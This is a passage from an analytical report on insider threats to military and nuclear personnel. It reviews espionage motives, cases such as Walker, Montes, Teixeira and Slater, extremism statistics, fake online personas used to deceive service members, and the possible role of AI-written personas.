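| Resentment, usually about work | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to help or please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The wish to please someone is the motive closest to grooming, and it became much more common. Some of the increase may come from fuller records, since the researchers recorded an average of two motives per person in the latest period and one and a half in the earliest. It was rarely the main motive, and the share of people for whom it was rose only from 7 to 10 percent. Affection seems to work mostly alongside money or ambition. The researchers had to infer these motives from press reports, court papers and books, and spies who have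 been caught tend to make their motives sound better than they were.

Money was the most common motive in every period, so it makes sense for a screening program to look for debt and unexplained wealth. But of the 172 people whose payments are known, 94 received nothing, and a credit check would have found no unexplained income in their cases. About half of the 94 were caught before they could hand anything over, and another quarter never asked for money.

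### John Walker and Ana Montes

The Pentagon set up the research center because of John Walker. Walker was a Navy radioman who handled coded communications, one of the most important jobs in sending a launch order. He spied for 20 years, recruited a ring of helpers and earned at least a million dollars. Authorities arrested him in 1985.

In 1955 police arrested Walker for burglarizing a gas station, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military, according to Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal. It is unclear whether the officials who later cleared him knew about the burglary or how much weight they gave it. They could reasonably have decided that a burglary in his youth was a poor guide to the sailor he became, as was presumably true of many other recruits with a similar past.

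Walker's income from spying was a better clue, because a million dollars over 20 years is $50,000 a year, which would have been hard to explain on Navy pay. Investigators could have found it only by checking on him again after he was cleared.

Ana Montes had no known criminal record and was already a Cuban agent when she began her career in intelligence. In 1984, while studying part time in Washington, she befriended another student, Marta Velazquez. Cuban intelligence had recruited Velazquez the year before, and Velazquez recruited Montes. In March 1985 the two women traveled to Cuba through Madrid and Prague on false passports from Cuban agents. In Cuba they learned to receive coded radio messages and practiced taking polygraph tests.

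Montes then became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, and she spied for Havana for 17 years. The vetting missed her training by Cuban intelligence because the Cubans had arranged the trip to leave no trace in her own passport.

According to Shaw and Sellers, she once walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, and she alienated others who worked on the same subject. Neither would have led a reasonable colleague to suspect that she was spying for Cuba. Authorities arrested her on September 21, 2001, sooner than they had planned, because they feared she would pass on plans for the American response to the September 11 attacks.

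Like Montes, Walter Kendall Myers took a government job in order to spy. He was a teacher who admired Fidel Castro, and he agreed to work for Cuba before looking for a post in Washington with access to secrets. The State Department cleared him, and he and his wife spied for three decades without pay.

### A submariner with a grievance

Herbig describes in detail an American counterpart to Edward Devenney, the submariner whom British vetting missed. Ariel Weinmann joined the US Navy in 2003, straight from high school, hoping for adventure and "a degree of honor". He failed the tests to become a linguist and instead helped operate the weapons systems on a submarine. Herbig doesn't say whether Weinmann was in PRP.

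An entry check would have found an idealistic teenager with a steady girlfriend. His grievances came later. He disliked the competition and petty favoritism on board. When the submarine came home, he missed his first homecoming celebration because he had to stand guard on deck. His girlfriend, to whom he was secretly engaged, then returned the ring because her parents were sending her to college in Switzerland.

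Weinmann started planning to desert that day. He stole a laptop, downloaded technical manuals for the Tomahawk cruise missile and secret files on 29 Austrians, and flew to Vienna in July 2005, hoping to trade the files for asylum and live near her. When the Austrians turned him away, he left a printed manual at the Russian embassy and received nothing in return. He was on his way to defect when a customs officer in Dallas noticed his name on a list of deserters.

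The Navy caught him because he had run away, and it discovered the espionage afterwards. If he had stayed on the submarine and copied the same files, there would have been no warrant. His shipmates might have noticed his resentment, but a sailor who complains about guard duty and has just lost his fiancée is not unusual.

### The critical path

Weinmann's story fits a model that is popular with people who study insiders. Shaw and Sellers call it the critical path. They reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and found four elements, which tended to build up in roughly this order:

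1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, heavy drinking, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts.
2. Stressors, which can be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behavior that other people can see, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported travel.
4. A poor response by the organization, which may ignore the problem or handle it so badly that the person becomes angrier.

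The hostile act comes at the end of the path, usually after some preparation. The more of these elements a person accumulates, the greater the risk. Shaw and Sellers also stress that most people on the path never reach its end, and that a good manager or a change of luck can take them off it.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, was under stress from his mother's sudden death and, about a year later, his wife's cancer diagnosis. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

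The model explains less about how a stressed person comes to take the first step. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, is a good example. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was secretly working for a Chinese contact. Kuo offered him the kind of well-paid consulting job he hoped to have after he retired, took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Kuo first asked him for public reports, and only later for restricted and classified ones.

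Each request was only slightly worse than the one before. By the time Bergersen was taking cash for a classified report, he was telling Kuo that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Even then, Kuo had partly deceived him by saying that the information was going to Taiwan. Herbig mentions research suggesting that people feel obliged to return favors without quite noticing why, which would help to explain how the friendship led to a crime.

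A clearance review might have picked up Bergersen's gambling, but the early favors would have looked like part of an ordinary friendship between two men with business plans. A colleague who knew about the favors would have had little to report.

### Prediction and hindsight

To use the critical path to find the next Weinmann, a commander would need to know how often ordinary people show the same signs. The research behind the model doesn't measure this because it starts with the offenders. In one study of convicted spies that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 had problems with alcohol. In another, 78 percent of insiders had experienced something bad at work before they first contacted a foreign government. But a poor performance review and a stressful office both counted, and a large share of honest employees could report one or the other.

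Even if every element were informative, few of the people it singled out would be spies. Suppose that one person in 10,000 in a workforce is spying, and that each of the four elements is twice as common among spies as among everyone else. If the elements were independent, someone who showed all four would be about 16 times as likely as average to be a spy, or roughly 1 in 625. The real figure would be lower, because stress causes much of the odd behavior and the elements therefore overlap. (All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

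Hindsight also makes it easy to find predispositions. Shaw and Sellers count Montes's travel as a warning sign. She spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico and her junior year of college in Madrid, where they suggest Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Herbig, drawing on the indictment of Velazquez, places the recruitment in Washington several years later. If Herbig is right, the year in Madrid may have had nothing to do with her recruitment. Thousands of harmless students have also spent a year abroad.

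The fourth element is especially hard to test. Managers can respond badly by doing too little or too much, so almost any response that came before a betrayal will look like a mistake afterwards. To show that the model predicts anything, researchers would have to score a large group of employees in advance, follow them for years and compare those who spied with those who didn't, but spies are so rare that even a study of 10,000 people might include only one or two.

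In a later overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw says practitioners have been closely involved in developing the model. Their involvement suggests that the model matches what investigators see in real cases, but it isn't evidence that the model would have identified those cases beforehand.

The model is more useful as advice to managers. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on his company's executives and began hacking the company several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him when they removed him. Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of the sabotage incidents in a study of critical computer systems. Commanders therefore have good reason to treat decertified officers decently.

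The model has a more basic problem with manipulation, because its four elements describe how someone comes to do harm on purpose. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That may be true, but an unwitting insider can do harm without being hostile, and might have no predisposition, unusual stress or record of odd behavior. Shaw and Sellers adopt a Pentagon definition of insiders that includes such people, but their model doesn't explain how they come to do harm.

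### Choosing people and watching them

Many of these spies seem to have become willing to betray their country only after they were cleared. Weinmann is one example. Another is Harold Nicholson, a career CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed an expensive divorce. Half of the people in Herbig's latest group were 40 or older when they began spying, so many had probably held responsible jobs for years. This agrees with the studies that led Schouten to doubt the long-term value of entry screening.

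Herbig's tables don't show when each person first thought of spying, so the evidence that most did so after vetting is indirect. Montes and Myers are clear exceptions, and they did some of the longest-lasting damage. Entry checks have also worked in some cases. Chinese intelligence paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, $70,000 to find a government job. He applied to the CIA and lied about his Chinese contacts, but the FBI arrested him before he saw any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably realized early on that he was lying.

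If people change after they are cleared, it makes sense to keep monitoring them, but monitoring has an uneven record too. Nicholson failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, sixteen months after he began spying, and the surveillance that followed led to his arrest a year later.

James Fondren's case shows how a later check can fail. Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, had been writing paid papers for Kuo's Chinese contact since the late 1990s. In 2001 he took a Pentagon job and regained his Top Secret clearance after the government vetted him again, although a foreign service was already cultivating him. He then stopped emailing the contact and sent everything through Kuo.

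Reporting rules have the same weakness when the officer wants to protect someone. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command, fell in love with a Chinese graduate student he met at a conference in 2011. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported her but changed her name to a man's. He also passed her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans and early warning radars. His lawyer said he had acted out of love and never meant to harm the United States. Because Bishop knew enough to hide her identity, his record at least contained a lie that someone could have checked.

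Other people do catch spies. Of the 258 methods of detection that Herbig recorded, 71 were tips and 83 were surveillance. These figures are rough, because investigators often conceal how they found someone and usually begin surveillance after they suspect a person. Still, the figures support the idea behind continuing evaluation.

Herbig is also encouraged that long spying careers have become rarer. Of the people who began before 1980, 37 percent spied for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1989. Part of that drop must come from the limits of her data, which end in 2015. Anyone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and a careful spy who began in 2000 and was still undetected would not appear in them.

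The same gap affects every figure in the database, because the files contain only people whom the authorities caught or identified. Those people may have been more impulsive, greedier or less well trained than the ones who escaped detection. The database may be missing other cases like Montes's, in which a foreign service planned everything from the start. If so, it makes entry screening look less important than it is.

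People who never knew they were helping anyone are missing from the 209 for a different reason. The main American espionage laws generally require intent, or at least reason to believe that the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. A submariner who innocently told a groomer a patrol date would probably not meet that test, so he would not be counted among them, however often this happened.

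## Service members drawn in by online communities

Herbig's data end in 2015, so they don't include Jack Teixeira, a young airman who posted hundreds of classified documents in an online chat group to impress his online friends. His superiors had warned him twice about his conduct before the FBI arrested him.

### Jack Teixeira and the Discord leaks

Teixeira enlisted in the Massachusetts Air National Guard in September 2019. He maintained an intelligence wing's classified workstations at a base on Cape Cod. The job required a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence, which the government granted him in 2021, when he was about 19.

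In January 2022 an Air National Guardsman began passing secret material to people on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He used a secure workstation to run hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties. He typed out some of what he found, and other users spread it further. He also posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all with their classification markings still visible. Some described the war in Ukraine, including troop movements on a particular date.

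His superiors saw part of this. They told him once not to take notes on classified intelligence and another time to stop his "deep dives" into it, but he continued. Shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and encouraged his online acquaintances to do the same, so he clearly knew he had done something wrong. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and that November a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

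Teixeira said he had leaked the documents to feel important, to win the admiration of his anonymous online friends and to correct what he saw as false accounts of the war in Ukraine, according to an FBI agent quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for ‘Exceptionally Grave’ Leak* (2024). The last reason is somewhat political, but the authorities did not describe him as serving a movement or a foreign government. The Air Force's inspector general found that he had acted alone, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. His sentence bars him from contact with foreign agents as a precaution, but this is not evidence that he had any.

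He wanted standing in a group and had secrets to offer. He was not recruited, and probably not groomed either, since nobody seems to have built up his trust in order to get documents from him. Someone who did want documents could have exploited his wish for standing by inventing an admirer for him. He would also have been hard to pick out at the entry check, because wanting to be admired by friends is common among 19-year-olds.

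### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's inquiry was separate from the criminal case. It examined the atmosphere in the unit and whether the wing had followed the rules, and covered some organizations outside the wing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*.

The Air Force's report, published in December 2023, blamed Teixeira's superiors for a "lack of supervision". It also found that staff had confused being able to open a classified system with having a reason to read what was on it, a requirement known as need to know. Many had "disregarded" this requirement, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). The rule is hard to apply to computer specialists like Teixeira, who need access to the whole system to repair it but seldom need to read its contents.

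The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for failing to stop Teixeira. It removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the wing's intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Air Force also tightened its need-to-know rules and changed how it controls access to classified data. These reforms should reduce how much a future leaker can collect, but they do little to help a supervisor find out that a young airman cares more about a chat group's opinion than about the rules.

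If Teixeira had been in PRP, his superiors would have had to report the two warnings. A certifying official could have suspended him after the first one while someone investigated why a computer repairman was taking notes on intelligence. His superiors had the facts they needed but only reprimanded him. They may have thought he was just too interested in the subject, which would have been a reasonable guess about most airmen who did the same.

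### Melzer, Bridges and Pistolis

Ethan Melzer, an Army private, planned an ambush of his own unit. In the days before it was due to deploy to Turkey, he sent details of its location, movements and security to members of the Order of the Nine Angles, an occult neo-Nazi group, hoping they would help bring about a mass killing. The Justice Department's *U.S. Army Soldier Charged with Terrorism Offenses for Planning Deadly Ambush* describes the 2020 charges. He was later sentenced to 45 years in prison for offenses including attempted murder of service members and support for terrorists, according to the department's *Former U.S. Army Soldier Sentenced To 45 Years In Prison*.

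Melzer joined the Army in 2018 and the group about a year later, according to the government's account as reported by Fox News, although the US attorney said he had "infiltrated" the Army for the group. If those dates are right, even a perfect entry check in 2018 would have found no membership, though it might have found interests that pointed that way. His case would then belong with those of the spies who changed after the government had cleared them.

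Cole Bridges, another Army private, tried to help the Islamic State (ISIS) attack American troops in the Middle East by giving it tactical advice. He was sentenced to 14 years, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Soldier Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. *Prohibited Extremist Activities in the U.S. Department of Defense* (Levine, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports that he discussed his plans with a supposed ISIS supporter who was really an undercover FBI agent. A hostile intelligence service could presumably use an invented contact in the same way, though Bridges seems to have been a willing partner.

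Vasillios Pistolis, a Marine lance corporal, belonged to Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group. A photographer photographed him clubbing a man with a flagpole at the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and he boasted on social media the same day of cracking three skulls. The Marine Corps convicted him of disobeying orders and making false statements, and discharged him.

It is unclear what these three men's comrades noticed. The FBI agent exposed Bridges's plan. Pistolis advertised his own violence, though to an online audience.

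Outsiders or coworkers raised the alarm in two lesser cases. *AP finds that a Pentagon-funded study on extremism in the military* (Smith and Dearen, 2024) describes a complaint to a Pentagon hotline about a service member in Germany. Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when a mob tried to keep President Trump in power after he lost the election, the service member had told his cousin on Facebook that he would join the cousin if he were not posted abroad. In the other case, a contractor at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had spread conspiracy theories and dialed in to work meetings from the protest that day. Someone complained two days later, and the contractor lost the job.

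The table's last column is a judgment, based on PRP's reporting rules, of what a certifying official would have heard if each person had been in the program.

| Person | Visible at work | Out of colleagues' sight | Would the official have heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira | Unrelated searches, note-taking, two warnings | Posts to the chat group | Of the warnings, if superiors obeyed the rules; not of the posts |
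| Melzer | Unclear | Contact with the neo-Nazi group | Probably only from investigators |
| Bridges | Unclear | Advice to a supposed ISIS contact | Probably only from the FBI |
| Pistolis | Unclear | Violence at the rally, online boasts | Once the photograph or the boasts came to light |
| Service member in Germany | Unclear | Facebook messages to a cousin | Only if the hotline passed on the complaint |
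| Contractor | Calls from the protest, conspiracy theories | Possibly more online | Yes, from coworkers |

What colleagues noticed was usually something PRP already asks them to report. The signs that would have revealed the motive (the admiring friends, the group, the ISIS contact) were mostly online. A chatbot conversation would be even harder to discover, because there may be no cousin, fellow group member or undercover agent on the other end to report it.

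### How many extremists serve in the armed forces

After the Capitol attack, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an independent study of extremism in the armed forces. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works mainly for the Pentagon, did the research between June 2021 and June 2022 and published the study, by Levine and colleagues, in December 2023.

Levine and colleagues used the Pentagon's definition of extremist activity, which covers using or advocating unlawful force to deprive people of their rights or to achieve political, religious, discriminatory or ideological goals. The definition applies to conduct, not beliefs. They estimated that there were fewer than 100 substantiated cases a year among serving members. Most seem to have involved symbols, offensive speech or contact with unsuitable organizations, and few if any involved plans for violence.

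The sources were patchy. The Pentagon's inspector general had counted 92 cases in the first nine months of 2021 in which the services took action, a rate of more than 120 a year, but that figure included cases involving criminal gangs. The services counted cases differently, and the inspector general had not verified their numbers. An Air Force system that had been running for about a year had flagged three cases.

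As a check, the researchers searched 5,803 written opinions of military appeal courts from 2011 to 2021 for words that suggest extremism or gangs. They read the 78 opinions that matched and kept 17. Seven of those concerned gangs, which left ten extremism cases in eleven years. Minor offenses and plea bargains rarely lead to written opinions, so the search could find only a small share of cases.

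More recent figures look higher. The services recorded 183 formal allegations in the 2023 fiscal year, 130 of them in the Army, according to POGO's *Army Struggling to Spot and Report Extremism, Audit Shows*. Because these are allegations and not proven cases, they can't show whether the problem had grown. They may partly reflect soldiers' greater willingness to report.

The other main source is START, a research center at the University of Maryland, which collects public records of extremists in the United States. It counts people whose beliefs led them to commit a crime, violent or not, or to join an extremist organization. START's *Radicalization in the Ranks* (2024) found 730 people with US military backgrounds who had committed extremist crimes between 1990 and 2023. It calls the problem limited but possibly growing, and centered on veterans. In an earlier edition, which Levine and colleagues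 cite, 383 of 458 such people had left the military before they were arrested, most of them at least six years earlier. The other 75, arrested over more than three decades, were still serving.

### The dispute over the figures

Levine and colleagues found no evidence that violent extremists were more common in the armed forces than in the country as a whole. Pete Hegseth, then a Fox News host, told viewers that the study had disproved the idea that the military had an extremism problem.

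Smith and Dearen, reporters for the Associated Press, found serious faults in the study of extremism in the military. It relied on arrests for the Capitol attack up to January 1, 2022, when 82 of the 704 people charged, or 11.6 percent, had military backgrounds. By the time the study was published, the number had risen to 209, or 15.2 percent, and the share later reached 18 percent. Michael Jensen, START's lead researcher on the subject, said START had offered its full data and heard nothing more. The study also reported no evidence of violent extremism among civilian staff or contractors, although Michael Miselis, a contractor with a security clearance, had pleaded guilty to rioting over the Charlottesville rally.

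The Institute for Defense Analyses replied that it had used the best data available at the time. It later pointed out that its report had warned readers not to take missing data on civilians and contractors as proof that nothing had happened. That is fair, but the warning was easy to miss beside the headline finding.

The arrest figures for the Capitol attack matter less for nuclear screening than the dispute over them suggests, because nearly all the arrested people with military backgrounds were veterans who no longer had access to weapons. Fewer than ten of the first 704 people arrested were serving. Jensen himself called the attack "an absolutely terrible event" for estimating extremism among active troops, since most of them could not have gone to Washington even if they had wanted to.

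A more relevant START figure is that active-duty members made up 3.2 percent of extremist cases between 2017 and 2022, while fewer than 1 percent of American adults are on active duty. Part of the gap exists because most service members and most extremist offenders are men. Even among American men, the active-duty share is at most a little under 2 percent, still well below 3.2. Age differences might explain some of the remaining gap. The true figure could also be higher than 3.2 percent, because the military sometimes removes extremists through administrative discharges that it doesn't make public.

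Of 451 people with military backgrounds who committed extremist crimes between 1990 and 2022, START (2023) classed 170 as mass-casualty offenders. It found that military service was the strongest individual predictor of being a mass-casualty offender. But Levine and colleagues cite START figures showing that plots by people with military ties succeeded less often than other extremists' plots, 35 percent of the time compared with 55 percent.

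### What the Pentagon forbids

In December 2021 the Pentagon rewrote its rules on extremist activity to include online conduct. Posting, sharing or even liking extremist content could now count as extremist activity, according to Military Times' *New in 2022* (2022). The rules still prohibited only active participation, so a member of an extremist group such as the Ku Klux Klan would not automatically be in breach, according to Yousef's *The Pentagon has announced new rules to counter extremism* (2021).

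A supervisor could reasonably find this confusing, since a click online might break the rules even when membership in a group did not. Service members of all ranks told Levine and colleagues that they did not know or did not understand the standards. The researchers also found that the questions in clearance and suitability checks still concentrated on threats from the Cold War and the war on terrorism. PRP's allegiance criterion has the same gap. The researchers recommended asking people directly about prohibited extremist activity and encouraging colleagues to report concerns early.

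In the summer of 2024 the Army made it easier to punish soldiers for radical behavior. But Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, told senators at his confirmation hearing that "focusing on extremism" had created a climate in the ranks that felt political. In March 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general halted a review of the military's efforts against extremism, according to *Pentagon Watchdog Halts Review of Military Efforts to Root Out Extremism* (2025).

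The December 2021 instruction seems to have remained in force despite the change in emphasis. The DoD Inspector General still cited it as the standard in the January 2026 edition of the annual report that Congress requires on supremacist, extremist and gang activity in the armed forces.

Hegseth's complaint has some support in the research. Levine and colleagues thought that widespread political division in the ranks might be a greater risk to the military than the radicalization of a few members, and they advised counseling before punishment for anything that was not plainly criminal. Someone had also flagged Hegseth himself as a possible insider threat over a tattoo that has been linked to extremist groups. Much of what a missile officer's colleagues might notice is, like a tattoo, hard to interpret.

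A sergeant who is unsure whether to mention a friend's new opinions will take some notice of what senior leaders say. If they treat the subject as a political distraction, he has one more reason to say nothing. Nobody has measured whether reporting fell after 2025.

### Nuclear duty

No one in these cases is publicly known to have held PRP certification at the time. Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing, and Melzer belonged to an airborne brigade. The case closest to a nuclear connection is in one of the seventeen court opinions, about an airman who formed a branch of the Crips, a criminal gang, in Minot, North Dakota. Minot has a base with nuclear missiles, but the list does not give the airman's duties, and a street gang is a different problem from an ideology. Another opinion concerns a sailor who meant to build a bomb to damage his ship, with no sign that nuclear weapons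 were involved.

This absence is weak evidence that the screening works. If there are 100 substantiated cases a year among roughly two million service members, including the Guard and reserves, the annual rate is one per 20,000 people. At that rate, a program the size of PRP in 2016 would have a case only about once every two years, even if its members were no more reliable than anyone else, and most of those cases would involve a symbol or a remark. The Air Force could have handled several of them quietly without the decertification figures showing it.

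## Fake online personas used against military personnel

Researchers have used fake online personas to befriend service members and study their reactions, and intelligence services have done so to obtain secrets. Jack Teixeira's online friends, by contrast, were real people.

### Two staged tests

In 2010 Thomas Ryan, co-founder of Provide Security, invented a Navy cyberthreat analyst named Robin Sage, with profiles on Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. Her name came from a US Army Special Forces exercise, which should have made military people suspicious. In 28 days she collected hundreds of connections, including executives at the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, according to *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (2010), the summary of Ryan's talk at the Black Hat security conference. People offered her gifts, jobs and speaking invitations. About 300 of her connections worked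 in the military, intelligence or security, according to IT World Canada's *Fake femme fatale shows social network risks*.

Neither account gives the number of people who turned her down, so the 300 could be most of those she approached or a small fraction. Ryan thought her sex and looks contributed a lot to her success, but he ran only one persona, so he couldn't separate their effect from that of her impressive credentials or growing list of contacts.

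Accepting a stranger's contact request is far less serious than betraying a secret, but it can still give away useful information. In the most worrying case, an Army Ranger accepted the fake persona Robin Sage as a friend. His photos from Afghanistan contained location data, so she could see where he was without asking him, according to Dark Reading's *'Robin Sage' Profile Duped Military Intelligence, IT Security Pros*.

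Some people checked her story and found she was fake, but nobody put out a real warning, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. PRP might not have helped much, because its members must report one another, not suspicious strangers on LinkedIn.

In the second test, the researchers also tried to change what soldiers did. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes an experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia. The research team joined the group playing the enemy in a military exercise in an unnamed allied country. They spent three to four weeks preparing, and wanted to know whether they could get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties.

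They identified every member of certain units, located several battalions and learned about troop movements. All the soldiers they deceived through direct contact gave them phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment. Bay and Biteniece say they also induced "undesirable behaviour", but withhold the success rate for security reasons and don't give the number of soldiers targeted.

Business Insider, relying on a report in Wired, said that the team identified 150 soldiers, persuaded some to leave their posts and spent $60. The number of soldiers it manipulated could be much smaller than 150. The $60 presumably leaves out weeks of staff time, the expense that a language model would be most likely to reduce.

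The soldiers reported several of the fake profiles and pages, and someone once circulated a warning. Facebook suspended three of the team's five fake profiles. The soldiers did better than Robin Sage's contacts, which Bay and Biteniece attribute to recent publicity about the abuse of social media.

This is only mildly encouraging for nuclear screening, because many people can see and report a page that impersonates the armed forces, while a private friendship may be visible only to the officer and perhaps his family. The test also can't show how nuclear crews would behave, since soldiers may be more casual in an exercise than around real weapons. NATO StratCom COE later suggested an adversary could use the same methods to undermine decision-making within NATO, but the exercise didn't test that.

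### Indian missile staff and Israeli soldiers

Indian police have brought several cases in which someone posing online as a woman approached people with access to military secrets. The Indian press calls these "honey traps", meaning that the supposed woman offers romance or sex. They are among the few public clues to how Indian defense workers respond to such approaches.

Nishant Agarwal was an engineer at BrahMos Aerospace, an Indian-Russian company that makes a cruise missile. Police arrested him in 2018, the same year he won a young scientist award. In June 2024, a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for spying for Pakistan. It found that he had been in touch with Pakistani agents who used the names Neha Sharma and Pooja Ranjan, according to India Today NE's *Life imprisonment for Ex-Brahmos engineer convicted of spying for Pakistan's ISI*.

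On December 1, 2025, the Bombay High Court threw out most of that verdict. According to the legal news service SCC Online, the judges found no proof that Agarwal had meant to harm India or that any data had leaked. His chats with a third persona, Sejal Kapoor, showed that he wanted a job overseas. He had downloaded software, allegedly malware, at her instruction, which the court held was at most negligence. It upheld only a three-year sentence, which he had already served, and he left jail the next night.

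The acquittal on the main charges is not final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge from the Uttar Pradesh police, who had brought the case, and set August 31 as the date for the response, according to Hindustan Times' *SC agrees to hear UP's plea against Bombay HC order* (2026).

If the High Court is right, Agarwal is a good example of an unwitting insider. He thought he was dealing with a recruiter, and he made his laptop accessible by following her instructions. The judges counted it in his favor that nobody had reported negatively on his work or noticed suspicious conduct. That is fair to a defendant, but it also means that his colleagues had nothing to report, and a certifying official with the same file would have had every reason to keep him.

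Pradeep Kurulkar was much more senior, and his case comes closest of all the Indian ones to the nuclear arsenal. He ran a laboratory of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government body that develops India's missiles. Police say a Pakistani agent posing as Zara Dasgupta, a software engineer in Britain, courted him with messages and video calls. The chats allegedly covered several weapons, including Agni 6, a planned long-range ballistic missile.

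According to The Indian Express' *Charges framed against ex-DRDO scientist Pradeep Kurulkar in espionage case*, police quote Kurulkar as telling her in October 2022 that a design report on the BrahMos was too highly classified to send by WhatsApp or email. He allegedly added that he would show it to her when they met. If the quotation is accurate, he knew not to send classified material electronically but was willing to break the more important rule against showing it to an unauthorized person.

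Kurulkar has not been convicted, and he says the information was already public. The Bombay High Court refused him bail in April 2026 because he might abscond or influence witnesses who used to work for him, according to ETV Bharat's *Honey-Trap Espionage Case* (2026). A Pune court framed charges that June, and the trial was due to start in July. The High Court said the contact lasted more than a year, but the dates police give, June 10, 2022 to February 24, 2023, span about eight months.

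In May 2026, police arrested a serving wing commander in the Indian Air Force. They allege that he chatted on WhatsApp with a suspected Pakistani operative from January 12 to April 1. Outlook India's *IAF Officer Allegedly Shared War Plans for Explicit Photos* (2026) reports that he allegedly uploaded a page of a "secret war plan" after receiving an explicit image, and offered more pages for more pictures. Another case followed in the port city of Visakhapatnam in October 2026, adding to what Hindustan Times' *From Navy sailors to a DRDO scientist* (2026) describes as a string of such cases.

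Israel's military announced in 2017, 2018 and 2020 that Hamas members had posed online as young women and persuaded soldiers to install apps that let Hamas spy on their phones. The soldiers didn't have to reveal anything on purpose, and many probably thought they were only flirting. The announcements come from one side in a war, which had good reason both to warn its troops and to play down the damage.

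### AI-written personas

People almost certainly wrote the messages in most of these cases. Ryan's test, Agarwal's arrest and the NATO exercise all came before ChatGPT, and Kurulkar's alleged contact began five months before its release. Fake personas worked well enough without AI, and it is unclear whether AI has made them more numerous or more convincing.

Official warnings have mostly concerned the deception itself. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former government employees that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were approaching them online while posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. A false job offer is a useful lure because answering one is ordinary. An officer about to retire can discuss consulting work for weeks before anyone asks for something improper, much as Gregg Bergersen did with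 a friend who gave him gifts.

AI companies also publish reports on misuse of their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that used its model Claude to help romance scammers write to their victims. This is good evidence that people use language models to write for invented characters, because Anthropic can see the requests on its own service.

AI companies have limited evidence about whether fake personas succeed, because the conversation with the victim usually takes place on another platform and the company often can't tell whether anyone replied. Companies also can't see how people use models that run on their own computers. Counterintelligence officers may find the messages that a target received, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote them.

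As a result, there seems to be no public count of service members deceived by AI-written personas, or any public comparison with personas run by hand. It is reasonable to infer from what language models can do that AI makes such operations cheaper, and researchers have tested parts of this claim in laboratory trials. The claim that AI has already made real operations against military staff more successful is still an assertion. The wing commander's alleged conversations took place in 2026, when an operative could easily have used a language model, but the police account describes only a suspected operative, not the tools he or she used.

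### David Slater

The most important case for nuclear screening is David Slater's. He worked at the Nebraska headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Slater had finished a military career and held a Top Secret clearance when he began passing secrets to someone he had met on a dating site.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Slater retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he started work at Strategic Command as a civilian employee of the Air Force and signed an agreement to protect some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. The same week, he took courses on unauthorized disclosure and on recognizing and reporting foreign intelligence threats.

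About six months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Slater began attending classified briefings on the war. From around February to April 2022 he exchanged emails and online messages with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

She began modestly, asking on March 7 whether he trusted an American intelligence claim about the number of Russian troops in Ukraine. Four days later she asked what was on the screens in the "special room". By March 15 she was thanking him for telling her about NATO officials' travel before it was on the news, and calling him "my secret informant love". According to the indictment, he sent her classified information about military targets on March 28 and about Russian capabilities on April 13. Prosecutors selected these messages, and the indictment quotes only her side, so it is hard to tell how much he volunteered.

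On July 10, 2025, Slater pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to disclose national defense information, and prosecutors dropped two other counts. On October 8, a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, a $25,000 fine and a year of supervised release, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, an account by the Air Force's investigators. The maximum prison term was ten years.

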